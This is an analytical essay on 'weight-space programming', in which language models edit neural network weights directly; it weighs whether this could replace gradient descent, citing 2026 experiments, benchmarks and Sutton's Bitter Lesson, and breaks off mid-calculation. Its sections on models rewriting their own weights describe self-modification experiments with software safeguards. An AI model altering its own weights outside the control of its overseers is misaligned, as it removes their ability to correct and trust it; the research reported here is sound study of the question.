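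The result shows that a program can fill in a large part of a working language model without gradients, and that a trained network can make good use of what the program stored. But the tables contribute less to the model's ability than the 97% figure suggests. Without them, perplexity is only about 12% worse. They raised average accuracy on ten standard tasks by 1.2 points, with the largest gains on tasks where common associations help.

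A language model also did not work out the individual entries. Gemini chose what to count, and the values came from counting it in the text. Counting short sequences of words was already the standard way to build language models in the 1990s. The comparison also favours the tables, because both transformers trained on the same 10 billion tokens but the tables contain statistics from another 31.8 billion that the plain model never saw. Training the plain model on all 41.8 billion would show how much of the gain comes from the extra text. Replacing Gemini's 18 channels with a standard set of word counts would show how much comes from Gemini's design.

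Kim also tried to add new facts after training. Writing them into the tables failed because the last few tokens before an answer are usually part of a stock question, so the tables can't distinguish one question from another. Kim instead stored each fact as a separate record outside the tables. A record takes effect only if its subject appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the transformer's internal state closely matches the one stored with the fact. It then raises the score of the right answer above all others. After 10,000 additions, the model answered 99.9% of the questions about the new facts correctly and gave the same answers as before to 98.2% of unrelated ones. With fine-tuning or LoRA, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the facts, and both methods severely damaged it. A person or a language model can easily read, correct or delete the records, but that is because the method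 stores facts separately and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

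## Whether direct editing could replace gradient descent

Takehi and colleagues predict at the end of their summary that "our neural network weights will soon be natively optimized by LLMs". Read literally, this means that reasoning models will replace optimizers such as Adam and Muon, even for large networks. A weaker claim is that language models will repair networks that gradient descent has trained and write starting weights for networks that it will train. The repairs to Qwen and to the car's controller support part of the weaker claim. For the literal claim to hold, a language model would have to handle billions of weights and choose which ones to change about as well as gradient descent does.

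Goedecke compares direct editing to changing a compiled program's machine code, which people rarely read. He writes that language models can do this too, but that the best way to work on a program is still to edit its source code and recompile it. In his comparison, training corresponds to compiling. The analogy counts against the strong claim but fits the weaker one well, because programmers do patch compiled programs when they have lost the source code or need a small fix quickly.

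### Handling 800 million numbers

A weight written as −0.0137 takes about five tokens if the tokenizer separates the minus sign, the zero and the decimal point and groups the other digits in threes. All the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B would then take

800,000,000 × 5 = 4 billion tokens

Since 2025, leading language models have had context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of about a million tokens. At an estimated five tokens per weight, Qwen's weights would fill 4,000 of these windows, and they would still fill 800 if each weight took only one token. The car's controller, the largest network that Astra read as text, has 172,000 weights, which take 860,000 tokens by the same estimate, so it was probably already close to the limit.

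Reading weights as text is also slow. When Willison gave the Breakout network to the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it reasoned for 9 minutes and 41 seconds before naming the game. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same task would take ten months for a network the size of Qwen. Naming a game is much easier than choosing a new value for every weight.

Language models therefore have to handle large networks through code and summary statistics. A script can reduce each matrix to one figure, such as its largest weight divided by its median weight, and print the figures for a hundred matrices in well under a thousand tokens. This works when the fault changes the chosen figure. A fault spread across many slightly wrong weights would not change the largest weight or the median, so the editor would need a better statistic.

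A language model that edits weights through code can change a billion of them with a few lines of Python, but only in a pattern that a few lines can describe, such as subtracting a direction or adding a constant. Most of the information in a large network came from its training data, and nobody has a short description of it. A program can extract some of this information from text, as the one behind Kim's tables does, but then the data determine the weights' values. The size of a large network therefore doesn't prevent a language model from making simple edits to it, but does prevent the model from working out all the weights by reasoning, which replacing training would require.

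### Working out which weights to change

Researchers call the problem of finding out how much each weight contributed to an error credit assignment. Gradient descent solves it by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the layers. In the two-weight network from the first section, w₁ was 0.5 and w₂ was 3. An input of 2 gave a hidden value of 1 and an output of 3, when the right output was 5. Backpropagation then computes how fast the squared error changes with each quantity:

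for the output y: 2 × (3 − 5) = −4

for w₂: −4 × h = −4

for the hidden value h: −4 × w₂ = −12

for w₁: −12 × x = −24

Reusing the figure for h saves most of the computation in larger networks. If a thousand weights led into h, backpropagation would compute the −12 once and then do only one more multiplication per weight.

Backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight, but a forward and a backward pass together take only about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, whether there are a thousand weights or a billion. In a layer with n weights, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2n operations. The backward pass takes about 2n operations to compute the gradients that the previous layer needs and another 2n to compute the gradients for the layer's own weights. The main additional requirement is memory, because the software has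 to keep the hidden values from the forward pass.

An editor without gradients can get the same information by changing one weight slightly and remeasuring the error. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the error from 4 to about 3.976, which again gives a rate of about −24. But each test requires an extra forward pass and measures the effect of only one weight. Testing every weight in Qwen would take 800 million extra passes, and Astra had at most 50.

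The editor therefore has to rule out nearly all possible changes before it tests any, either by comparing hidden values on good and bad texts or by remembering what researchers have found in similar models. In the Qwen repair, reasoning worked well for identifying the fault but poorly for dividing the correction among thousands of columns. Astra spent most of the time choosing columns and strengths, which Barry's linear program did in minutes.

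Small improvements are also hard to measure. If a model solves half of 100 independent problems, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points, so an editor can't tell whether a change has gained one point. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,500 problems. Gradient descent also uses noisy measurements, but it doesn't require checking whether each step was an improvement. It takes thousands of small steps, and much of the noise averages out.

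Gradients only describe the effect of very small changes, a weakness that reasoning can make up for. Suppose w₁ in the small network starts at −0.5. For an input of 2, the hidden value is then zero, and so are both gradients. Training on positive inputs will never change the weights, but someone who knows the rule can write w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.5. The car's controller may have been stuck for a similar reason, since backing away from the ramp gains nothing until the car also makes the jump. A language model is most useful when someone can describe the right behaviour but small changes don't lead to it.

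### Models that edit themselves

Even if language models assign credit poorly now, the strong claim could come true if they improve quickly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* is the most direct study of whether they do. The researchers asked Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights to improve themselves at competition mathematics. Each model first answered 256 practice problems and received its graded answers. It could then use each of its 20 forward passes either to answer practice problems or to record its own residual stream. The copy that did the reasoning kept its original weights throughout, so a bad edit could not impair it.

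In each test of an edit, the original and edited models answered the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem, the software subtracted the original model's share of correct answers from the edited model's, then reported the average difference with its standard error. Comparing the models problem by problem removes the noise caused by some problems being harder than others.

In a second task, the researchers damaged a copy of each model and told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupted. The table shows the results with answers limited to 16,384 tokens. The last three columns are scores on 200 problems that no session had used.

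| Model | Result of editing itself | Undamaged (%) | Damaged (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit | 9.0 | 0.0 | No repair |
| 4B | Withdrew its edits | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 9B | Fell from 47.5% to 0.0% | 47.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 27B | Withdrew its edit | 58.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 |

The smaller models failed in different ways. About 90% of the 2B model's code runs produced errors, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model guessed at edits, such as adding random noise. Its edited versions solved nothing in any of 17 tests, yet it kept adding edits until nearly the end of the session. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not detect a loss of accuracy, and it submitted an edit that ruined the model.

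#### The damaged copy

The researchers damaged the 27B model by replacing eight rows of the MLP's last matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random numbers whose spread was 200 times that of the original weights. The model first guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then divided the largest weight by the median in each of 112 output matrices. The ratio was 1,397 for the matrix in layer 30 and no more than 162.3 for any other. After more attempts, the model capped every weight in that matrix at 15 times the median, did the same in 19 others, and submitted the result.

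The researchers then tested the parts of this repair separately. The change to the layer-30 matrix alone raised the copy's score to 55.0%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%. With only the changes to the other 19 matrices, the copy solved one problem out of 200. The model had found the right matrix, but its needless changes to undamaged ones lowered the score by 22 points. It also repaired the damaged rows crudely. Their size (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) was 3.85 originally, 825 after the damage and 39.7 after the repair. Setting all eight rows to zero would have brought them ten times closer to their original values than the model's repair did.

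The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on written mathematics. Across six image benchmarks, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. The researchers take this as evidence that the model repaired the copy generally, not just its performance on one task. This is true, but the repair carried over to images because the damage was in layer 30, which every input passes through.

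The test was also easier than it may sound, because the damaged matrix stood out in the simplest statistics. Noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread barely affected the 27B model, so the researchers used 200 times. An engineer looking for corrupted memory could find the damaged matrix with a few lines of code. The 9B model's own code printed the spread of every such matrix, and the damaged one's was about eight times as high as any other, but the model did not comment on it.

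#### The gains on undamaged weights

The 27B model did better at editing itself when the researchers limited answers to 4,096 tokens, because faster tests let it run 15 instead of 5. It found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those that finished were correct. After several edits to late layers failed, it took a direction in layer 8 that separated finished from unfinished answers and weakened it by 5%. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, this raised its score from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small gain that was just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.038).

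The researchers then ran eight more sessions with a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit on practice problems that were not available in the session, and the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted edits in three sessions, which scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8% on the same 490 problems, and withdrew in the other five.

The best edit added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 layers that use linear attention, a cheaper form of attention that keeps a running summary of earlier text. According to the model, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose (6.6 points). The edit therefore probably helped the model finish answers it could already work out, as Astra's edit did for the small Qwen model.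 Because the edit is a single number, an engineer who suspected this bias could have found a good value with a few trials.

The edits did not build on one another, although the paper suggests that they did by emphasising that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, and each newly submitted edit replaced the one before. The sessions differed only in their random seed. Three different scores in random order have a one in six chance of being in rising order, so the steady improvement may be luck.

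*Self-WSP* (2026) describes a loop in which edits accumulate. A small model proposes one or two edits at a time, and software keeps an edit only if the edited model solves enough additional questions over two batches without doing worse on either. The edited model then proposes the next change. Random proposals are the important baseline, because this filter could produce some progress even if the model understood nothing about its weights.

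#### What the four sizes show

The paper concludes that a model's ability to rewrite itself "emerges with scale". The evidence is weak, because each of the smaller models had only one complete session per task. The 27B model succeeded in three of the eight sessions with the safeguard. If the 9B model had the same chance of success, it would still fail a single session with probability 5/8. The smaller models also never got the shorter token limit that helped the 27B model. Under the conditions that all four models shared, none improved itself.

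The design also varies the editor and the edited network together. A 27B model may be a better editor, or a 27B network may be easier to improve. Having the 27B model edit the 2B, 4B and 9B networks would separate these explanations. The transcripts suggest that the editor matters, since the 27B model took measurements where the smaller ones guessed.

The researchers describe what the larger model contributed as "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself", meaning that it chose useful measurements, tested its ideas and acted on the results. These general research skills would also make a model better at choosing training data or designing an optimizer. Goedecke expects language models to help AI research mainly by improving training. So even if the ability to edit weights grows quickly with scale, that alone doesn't imply that editing will overtake training, because training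 would be improving too.

### Language models inside the training run

Adam can be replaced without giving up gradients. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind trained a small network to turn gradients into weight changes, instead of using a formula. Google's VeLO (2022) was a much larger optimizer of this kind. Lion (2023), also from Google, is a short formula found by an automated search through possible programs. All three take gradients from backpropagation as input.

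Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reactive Optimizers* that optimizers from such searches run unchanged until training ends. Their method puts a coding agent inside the training run. The agent watches for problems such as a sudden rise in the error and rewrites the optimizer's source code as training continues, with separate rules for different groups of weights. On image and language tasks without a tuned recipe, the method matched or beat the best standard one. Jayden Teoh worked on this project and also co-wrote the MIT post, which came out 12 days later.

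An arrangement like this avoids the main difficulties of direct editing. The agent doesn't need to read the weights or work out which ones caused an error, because backpropagation does that, so the agent can concentrate on what fixed formulas handle badly. If the MIT prediction is only that language models will replace Adam and Muon, then Bai and colleagues have already shown an early version of it. The experiments offer much less support for the idea that language models will make gradients unnecessary.

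doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company's report on its own experiments, describes an agent with wider powers. It can change the data, the measure of error, the update rule and the architecture during training. Its most unusual tool is the code layer, a small program that the agent writes and inserts into the network. Gradient descent trains everything else, including how much the network relies on each code layer.

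The company tested this on CLRS-Text, a set of problems that require carrying out classical algorithms. An ordinary transformer solved problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at sizes in between, as if it could sort 8 or 12 numbers but not 10. Training for twice as long did not help. With code layers, accuracy at the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash modified itself with a code layer that read its hidden states. This raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, from 64% to 71%. The usual test sets for these contests total about 60 problems, so the gain is about four problems.

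The argument for code layers is that gradient descent is good at learning the many statistical patterns in large amounts of data but often learns shortcuts that fail on new inputs, whereas a program applies the same rule to every input. This division of labour is reasonable and consistent with Astra's results on the arcade games, but it assumes that gradient descent still does most of the learning.

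Alex Zhang, another of the MIT authors, has suggested using language models to write the initial weights of new architectures. Engineers normally start training from small random numbers. A language model could instead write in a few useful mechanisms, such as attention heads that copy earlier text, and leave gradient descent to learn the rest. The idea is most attractive for new architectures because nobody has yet learned from experience how best to initialize them.

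However, a compiled network may not be a good starting point for training. Most of its weights may be zero, as they were in Astra's Breakout network. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ in the small network are both zero. The gradient for w₂ is a multiple of h, which is zero, and the gradient for w₁ is a multiple of w₂, which is also zero. Neither weight ever changes, so the unit can't learn. The language model would have to replace such zeros with small random numbers without disrupting the mechanisms it had written. Kim's design avoids the problem by keeping the written tables fixed and training a separate network. doubleAI found that the same code layers behave differently when the agent inserts them during training rather than at the start, which is another reason for caution.

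### The missing comparison

Skianis and Likas come closest to a fair comparison of editing and training. Their editors had sixteen examples of each task. The runs that finished matched fine-tuning, and the sparsest of them changed only a few thousand weights. But the editors also used prior knowledge of the tasks. When limited to the examples, only the strongest editor stayed close to fine-tuning. In another version, the editors received a description of the task and inputs without answers. They worked out the answers themselves and reached 93% on new items, compared with 94% when they were given the answers.

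On a model with 7 billion weights, the direct edits averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for a trained rank-one change, but the 89.7% covers only the six edits that the editors completed. The edits also grew larger on this model, and the largest ones did damage. Skianis and Likas conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy", meaning that someone can look at the edited weights and find what the editor put there.

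The comparison should cover computing power as well as accuracy, because editing can use a lot of computation. Counting only forward passes hides how much. If Qwen writes 200 answers of 30,000 tokens in each of 50 passes, it processes 300 million tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass, so the same number of operations would train Qwen on 100 million tokens. Astra, a far larger model, uses additional computation for its own reasoning. Maier notes that the MIT post doesn't compare the Qwen repair with ways of stopping loops that use less computation. In the self-rewriting study, the best sessions took a few hours on one graphics processor, but the researchers compared the edited models only with the original, not with one fine-tuned for the same time on the same practice problems.

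Trained weight generators can look more efficient than they are if the resources used to train them are left out. *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls for treating weights as data that AI can generate, reports that generated weights often match fine-tuning while using orders of magnitude fewer resources to adapt a model. As with Astra, the overall saving depends on how often people use the generator after it has been trained.

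A fair test would give a direct editor and an ordinary training run the same starting network, data and total number of operations, counting those spent on the editor's reasoning. It would repeat both several times, count the failed runs, and measure accuracy on new problems along with any damage to other abilities. It should also vary the amount of data, because a language model's prior knowledge gives it a large advantage with sixteen examples, while gradient descent can learn a great deal from a billion examples that the language model would have no practical way to write down. To replace gradient descent, direct editing would have to match it on very large datasets, and nobody has tested that.

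## The argument that weight editing will replace code and tuning

Even if gradient descent still sets most weights, direct editing could change how AI systems do research on other AI systems. At present they mostly write training code and adjust hyperparameters, as human engineers do. They may work this way only because they imitate people, and language models able to read and write weights might do better with their own method. The MIT researchers' forecast points towards such a change.

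1. AI systems that do AI research work as people do: they write training code, run it and tune the hyperparameters.
2. People work this way because they cannot read or write weights themselves, so code and tuning are human habits, not requirements of the task.
3. The strongest language models can read and write weights.
4. Working on weights suits these models better than working through code and training runs.

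Conclusion: direct editing will replace much of the code and tuning in AI research.

Takehi and colleagues reported that language models can read and write weights. In a post on X reported by Franzen, Takehi also came close to concluding that weight editing will replace code and tuning, writing that models may diagnose and patch failures in raw weights "instead of training". To draw that conclusion from the finding, one also has to believe that code and tuning are only habits and that weights suit language models better.

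The description of current practice is mostly accurate, but some agents already work in ways that people don't, without editing any weights. For example, the coding agent in *Reactive Optimizers* watches a training run and rewrites the optimizer during the run, which few engineers would have the patience to do. Working in a way that suits machines may therefore involve writing more code than people do.

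### Why a language model still writes code

People use code partly because they can't multiply long lists of numbers in their heads, and partly because a few lines can describe a very large number of operations. Language models need that brevity as much as people do. Astra's edit to Qwen changed 131,072 weights. At five tokens per weight, writing out the new values would take about 655,000 tokens, while the formula and the list of 128 edited columns take well under a thousand. Code is also more reliable. A model that copied or calculated each value correctly 99.99% of the time would still get about 13 wrong. Most small errors would do no harm, but a missing minus sign or a misplaced decimal point might.

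The need for code therefore comes from the number of weights and would be the same for any editor. Astra worked without code in two of the experiments that involved changing or writing weights, the car repair and the arcade games. In both, the networks were small and a short rule described what they should do.

Direct editing also removes less code than the argument implies. The core of a training loop is only a few lines. Most of the code in a typical project loads the data, defines the network and checks the results, and an editor still needs all of that. Direct editing replaces the optimizer, and a written description can sometimes replace the loss, but somebody still has to choose the architecture and find a way to test the network.

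*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* shows how much preparation weight editing can take. The researchers assembled 3,000 practice problems, removed any that overlapped with well-known mathematics and science tests, set aside another 1,000 for evaluation, and wrote the software that compares the edited model with the original. They suggest that even people without special expertise may one day be able to improve a language model through "a conversation rather than a training run". In their experiments, however, the model interacted with a test system that experts had built for it.

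### Tuning without a training run

Gradient descent and Astra's edit to Qwen have the same general form:

W′ = W + αD

Here D is the direction of the change and α is its size. In gradient descent, D is the negative of the gradient and α is the learning rate. In the Qwen edit, D is −uuᵀW on the selected columns, where u is the loop direction. Astra settled on an α of 6 after trying smaller values, and this setting had much the same function as the learning rate it replaced.

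Not every edit needs such a setting. Edits to the two-weight network from the first section do not, because a simple formula gives the error for a change of any size to either weight. Qwen has no usable formula of this kind, because its mathematics score depends on thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. An editor may have good reasons for changing the weights in a certain direction, but has to find out by trial how far to go.

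Tuning is therefore necessary whenever the editor can't calculate the effect of a change in advance. Barry found that Astra spent most of its passes choosing columns and strengths for the Qwen edit, and the 27B model that edited itself also had to choose the size of its changes.

Reasoning can reduce the number of trials. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, so there are 276 ways to choose two of them. With four possible strengths and two ways of choosing the columns, that makes 2,208 combinations, but Astra had at most 50 passes. Experienced engineers narrow down their choices in a similar way instead of testing every possible learning rate.

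Each trial may also take less time. To test a learning rate, an engineer has to train a network with it, at least for a while, whereas an edit can be tested as soon as the editor makes it. This would save a lot of time for a network that takes weeks to train. The advantage was small for Qwen, because its answers were so long that each pass took about 17 minutes, and a short fine-tuning run on a model of that size can take about as long.

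Toumbourou noticed that the way Astra improved its Go network resembled training, and suggested calling it "LLM Descent". The name fits because Astra's procedure keeps the overall structure of gradient descent and changes only how each step is produced.

### Whether weights suit language models better

In the models that Goworek and colleagues tested, the ability to program a strategy for a game appeared earlier than the ability to put the same strategy into weights. If weights were the natural medium for language models, one would expect the ability to write weights to appear at least as early. The finding fits the idea that writing weights takes an extra step. Astra's Go network, for example, began as a program about liberties and eyes, which Astra then converted into weights. A model that can't work out the program can't do this conversion.

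Language models have also had far more practice with code. Their training data contains huge amounts of it, with names and comments that explain what each part is for, while weights have neither. A failing program often produces an error message, but a network with a wrong weight usually still runs and gives no error. More training on weights might narrow this gap.

*Position* argues that weights could become easier to work with because networks that perform well lie in structured, low-dimensional regions of weight space. If every good network of a certain design, with a million weights, could be described by its position along 50 directions, an editor would have to choose only 50 numbers instead of a million. But somebody would first have to find those directions, and the generators the paper describes learn them from large collections of networks, all of which must already have been trained.

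Another test is whether the language model's judgement improves the result. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 sessions in which a language model repaired five other models. The language model inspected the other models' predictions and summaries of their weights and hidden values, then chose from a set of projection recipes, which remove or keep the weights' components along certain directions. For a fault that affected both the attention and MLP weights, the repairs raised the average score from 24.89% to 71.25%. A script that chose from the same recipes also reached 71.25%. The match suggests that the language model and the script largely made the same repairs.

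This result is evidence that a language model is not necessary for this kind of work, but the researchers had supplied the operations, so it does not show whether the language model would have thought of them. A language model should have its greatest advantage over a script in deciding what kind of repair to attempt, and Astra did decide this for itself in Qwen. Barry's linear program later did most of the same job, but it used what Astra had found.

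*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) explores using training to make networks easier to edit, rather than replacing training with editing. Five language models edited image classifiers in more than 2,600 trials, either to correct errors or to change the label a classifier gives to some images. Each trial was scored on success, side effects on other images and any loss of accuracy. Some classifiers had ordinary training, while others had training designed to make later edits easier. The paper's own method, Edit-Ready Training, includes practice during training on the kind of direct edit that language models make.

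This preparation substantially raised the success rate where ordinary networks were hard to edit, and Edit-Ready Training gave the best average scores for both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If the finding holds for larger networks, engineers who want to edit their models will have a reason to train them differently. This will require more training code and probably more tuning, since rehearsing edits adds choices, such as how often to rehearse and which edits to use.

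The case for editing weights directly is strongest when a network already exists and has a specific fault. Franzen describes an AI debugger for neural networks, which he presents as a possibility and not an existing product. A developer would report a failure, and an assistant would look for the cause and propose a patch. Programmers kept writing programs after they got debuggers, and such an assistant would likewise supplement training.

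Testing whether weights or code are the better medium for AI research would require giving the same agent the same research problem twice, once with training code and once with access only to the weights. The agent could still fail in either medium because it lacked a good idea or misjudged its own results.

### What would make it a paradigm

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* lists "a new paradigm" first among its contributions, and *WeightBench* also uses the phrase. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularized the word "paradigm" in 1962, used it for an achievement that draws researchers away from competing approaches and leaves them problems to work on. To meet that standard, weight-space programming would have to produce results that existing methods can't match, and researchers outside the original group would have to take it up and agree on problems and benchmarks.

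More than a dozen papers by other groups appeared within a month, including ones from universities in Germany, Greece and the United States. The MIT team made this easier by releasing its complete logs. An engineer at the company Hugging Face used them to rebuild the edited Qwen model. Maier, who criticised several of the team's conclusions, wrote that very few results about AI capabilities can be checked so thoroughly.

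But many of these papers examine whether the original claims were right. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) proposes a framework for forward-only optimization, which improves a network by running it, without computing gradients. The full title of *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* raises the possibility that the ability is "just memorization on steroids". Criticism is normal in a new field, but it doesn't show that researchers are adopting the method for problems they already had. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* comes closer to showing this, since farmers wanted self-steering machines long before November 2026. A single month is also too short to tell whether the interest will last.

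Research on weights also predates the MIT post. By March 2026 there was enough of it for Han and colleagues to write a survey, and in May 2025 *NeuroGen* had proposed generating weights with a specially trained language model. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* cites work from 2021, 2023 and 2025 on constructing or compiling weights without a language model. The new result in November was that a general-purpose model could do some of this without special training. The commentator Kristjan Port thought it notable that such a model had interpreted another company's network and deliberately rewritten it, according to Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026).

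The looping Qwen model has become the field's most common shared problem. Barry's post and *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* both deal with it, as do several other studies, so readers can compare their methods directly. But many edits fix most of the loops, so fixing them is a poor test of how well an editor understands a network. Adding an ability that a language model lacks would be a better shared problem, because nobody has yet clearly done it by direct editing.

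The field also has its first benchmarks. On the 42 tasks of WeightBench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall, ahead of the smaller Claude models Sonnet 5.5 (0.466) and Haiku 5.5 (0.402) and of DeepSeek v4-flash (0.215). On the 38 tasks that GPT-6.1sol attempted, it scored 0.568 and Opus 0.546. These scores leave much room for improvement, and the order of the three Claude models suggests that the skill grows with general ability. The agents could write working control policies without running them, but they could not yet compress language models without data or patch them, and patching is the ability that matters most for the claim about AI research. The image benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz adds a second set of tasks with a careful count of side effects.

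Scores like these rank language models against one another. To compare editing with the established approach, a benchmark would also need scores for ordinary training on the same tasks. Skianis and Likas made this comparison and also found that the edited models did worse when the prompt was reworded. This is not surprising, because the sparsest edits depended on MLP units that respond to a particular prompt format.

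By early December 2026, no result in weight-space programming had clearly been beyond the reach of older methods. Ordinary code can play the same strategy as Astra's Breakout network, and a linear program and a change of settings each recovered most of the gain on Qwen. No older method has yet been shown to match the 27B model's improvement, but only because the researchers did not fine-tune the same model for comparison. A direct edit would meet this standard if it gave a large language model a new ability and beat fine-tuning with the same data and computing power.

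## What the Bitter Lesson implies for weight-space programming

With no such result yet, predictions about weight-space programming rely heavily on the history of AI. The best-known account of that history is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, by a large margin. The essay seems to support weight-space programming if the human knowledge in question is Adam and hand-written training code, but to count against it if that knowledge is Astra's ideas about paddles and Go stones.

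### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. During a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computation and can make quick progress by building in what they know about the problem. Soon afterwards, far more computation is available, and a method that can use it overtakes theirs. Researchers could pursue both approaches, but Sutton thinks they rarely do, because their time is limited, they become attached to one approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

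His first example is chess, where the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to check by 35, or by about 6 with a standard method for skipping moves that can't affect the result. A computer six times as fast can therefore search about one move further without any new knowledge of chess. Many researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game instead, and complained that brute force was not how people played.

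In Go, success came 20 years later and also depended on self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did more computation beat methods that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs searched for edges and simple solid shapes, while modern networks build in little more than convolution and a few invariances, such as the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in an image.

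Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. He also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry and build in only "meta-methods" that can find such things. He wants AI agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain "what we have discovered".

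### Sutton on language models

In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether large language models fit the lesson. Sutton said they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He added that systems that learn from experience might overtake language models once those models run out of human data.

Patel also raised a possibility very close to weight-space programming. Once AI systems can do AI research, millions of artificial researchers could craft a separate solution for every problem. Sutton replied that if those systems were not already superhuman, the knowledge they passed on would not be superhuman either. This is a good objection to an editor that only writes down what it knows. It is weaker against one that tests its edits, because the editor can learn something new from the results.

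Sutton became more critical in 2026. In July, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was leaving Keen, programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time. That month he said in an interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), that he was disappointed by the industry's long focus on human data after AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown how much a system could learn from simulated experience. He also restated the lesson in a speech covered in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), saying that agents should discover regularities for themselves. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode with him and his co-founder, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence. Both founders call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator and an agent has to keep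 updating what it has learned.

By these standards, Astra is a doubtful candidate for the next general method, because much of its knowledge comes from human writing. But it improved its Go network through practice games, which are a small-scale version of learning from experience.

### Optimizers as human designs

The argument that the Bitter Lesson favours weight-space programming starts from the fact that people designed much of ordinary training. For example, the optimizer Adam has two constants that determine how quickly old gradients lose influence. With the usual values, 0.9 and 0.999, it averages the gradients over roughly the last 10 steps and their squares over roughly the last 1,000. People chose these values because they worked well in experiments. People also choose the learning rate and write the training code. Takehi and colleagues are referring to such choices when they complain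 of simplistic biases in optimizers.

But reasoning by a large language model looks like a general method. The same model can work on a game, a car or another language model. With more computation, it can reason for longer, try more candidate edits or work in parallel with copies of itself. If its edits keep improving as computation increases, the Bitter Lesson implies that this reasoning should displace the fixed formulas, as learned features displaced hand-designed ones.

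In Peike Li's reading of "The Bitter Lesson", which fits this argument, human knowledge never disappears from AI but "keeps moving upstream" as scaling automates the layers below. Feature engineering was automated first, reinforcement learning is now automating part of objective design, and Li expects evaluation and alignment to follow. The optimizer could be another layer that scaling automates.

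The argument is weakest in its claim that Adam contains the kind of knowledge Sutton warned against. Sutton objected to building in researchers' "human knowledge of the domain", and Adam contains no knowledge of any domain. Its formula is the same for chess and for speech, which makes it a good example of the meta-methods he wants people to build. People did design its constants, but that proves little, because they also designed the search algorithm that beat Kasparov. The argument therefore depends on whether reasoning about weights improves with computation, and improves faster than training does.

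### Gradient descent as the method that won

The opposing argument is that gradient descent has already beaten human knowledge. It is the general method by which modern speech and vision systems learn, and both fields are among Sutton's own examples. A language model that reasons about weights brings human knowledge back. Astra's Go network counts liberties, and the digit classifier in Toumbourou's experiment began with line detectors, which are closely related to the edge detectors on Sutton's list of abandoned methods. If history repeats itself, networks like these will do well at first, but networks with more training will later outperform them.

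The arcade games are a small example. After longer training, PPO overtook Astra's unchanged networks in Asterix and Seaquest. It did not catch up in Breakout, but Sutton's argument is about domains too complex for anyone to capture fully, unlike Breakout.

In this opposing argument, Astra is like a 1980s expert who adds rules by hand. The comparison is only partly fair. Sutton's complaint about wasted time applies less to a language model. An engineer who spent years on features for speech could not reuse them for vision, but a language model can write new features for each problem in hours, and its labour, unlike an engineer's, gets cheaper as computation does. His other complaint still applies. If handwriting varies in more ways than anyone can describe, a description will leave some of them out, however cheaply a language model produces it.

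### The cost of predicting an edit

Some years before the MIT post, people on an online forum discussed whether AI systems could improve themselves by editing their weights. One thought a system could learn to predict the effect of an edit, as AI had learned to predict how proteins fold without simulating the physics. Another agreed that this was possible but doubted that it would use computation more efficiently than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This second participant thought the Bitter Lesson was consistent with the existence of cleverer methods than deep learning, and implied only that people who look for them by thinking hard about a task tend to lose to people who add more layers.

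A rough calculation shows that the answer depends on the size of the edited network. Take an imaginary editor that uses 100 billion weights for every token and reasons for 50,000 tokens. At about two operations per weight and token, this costs

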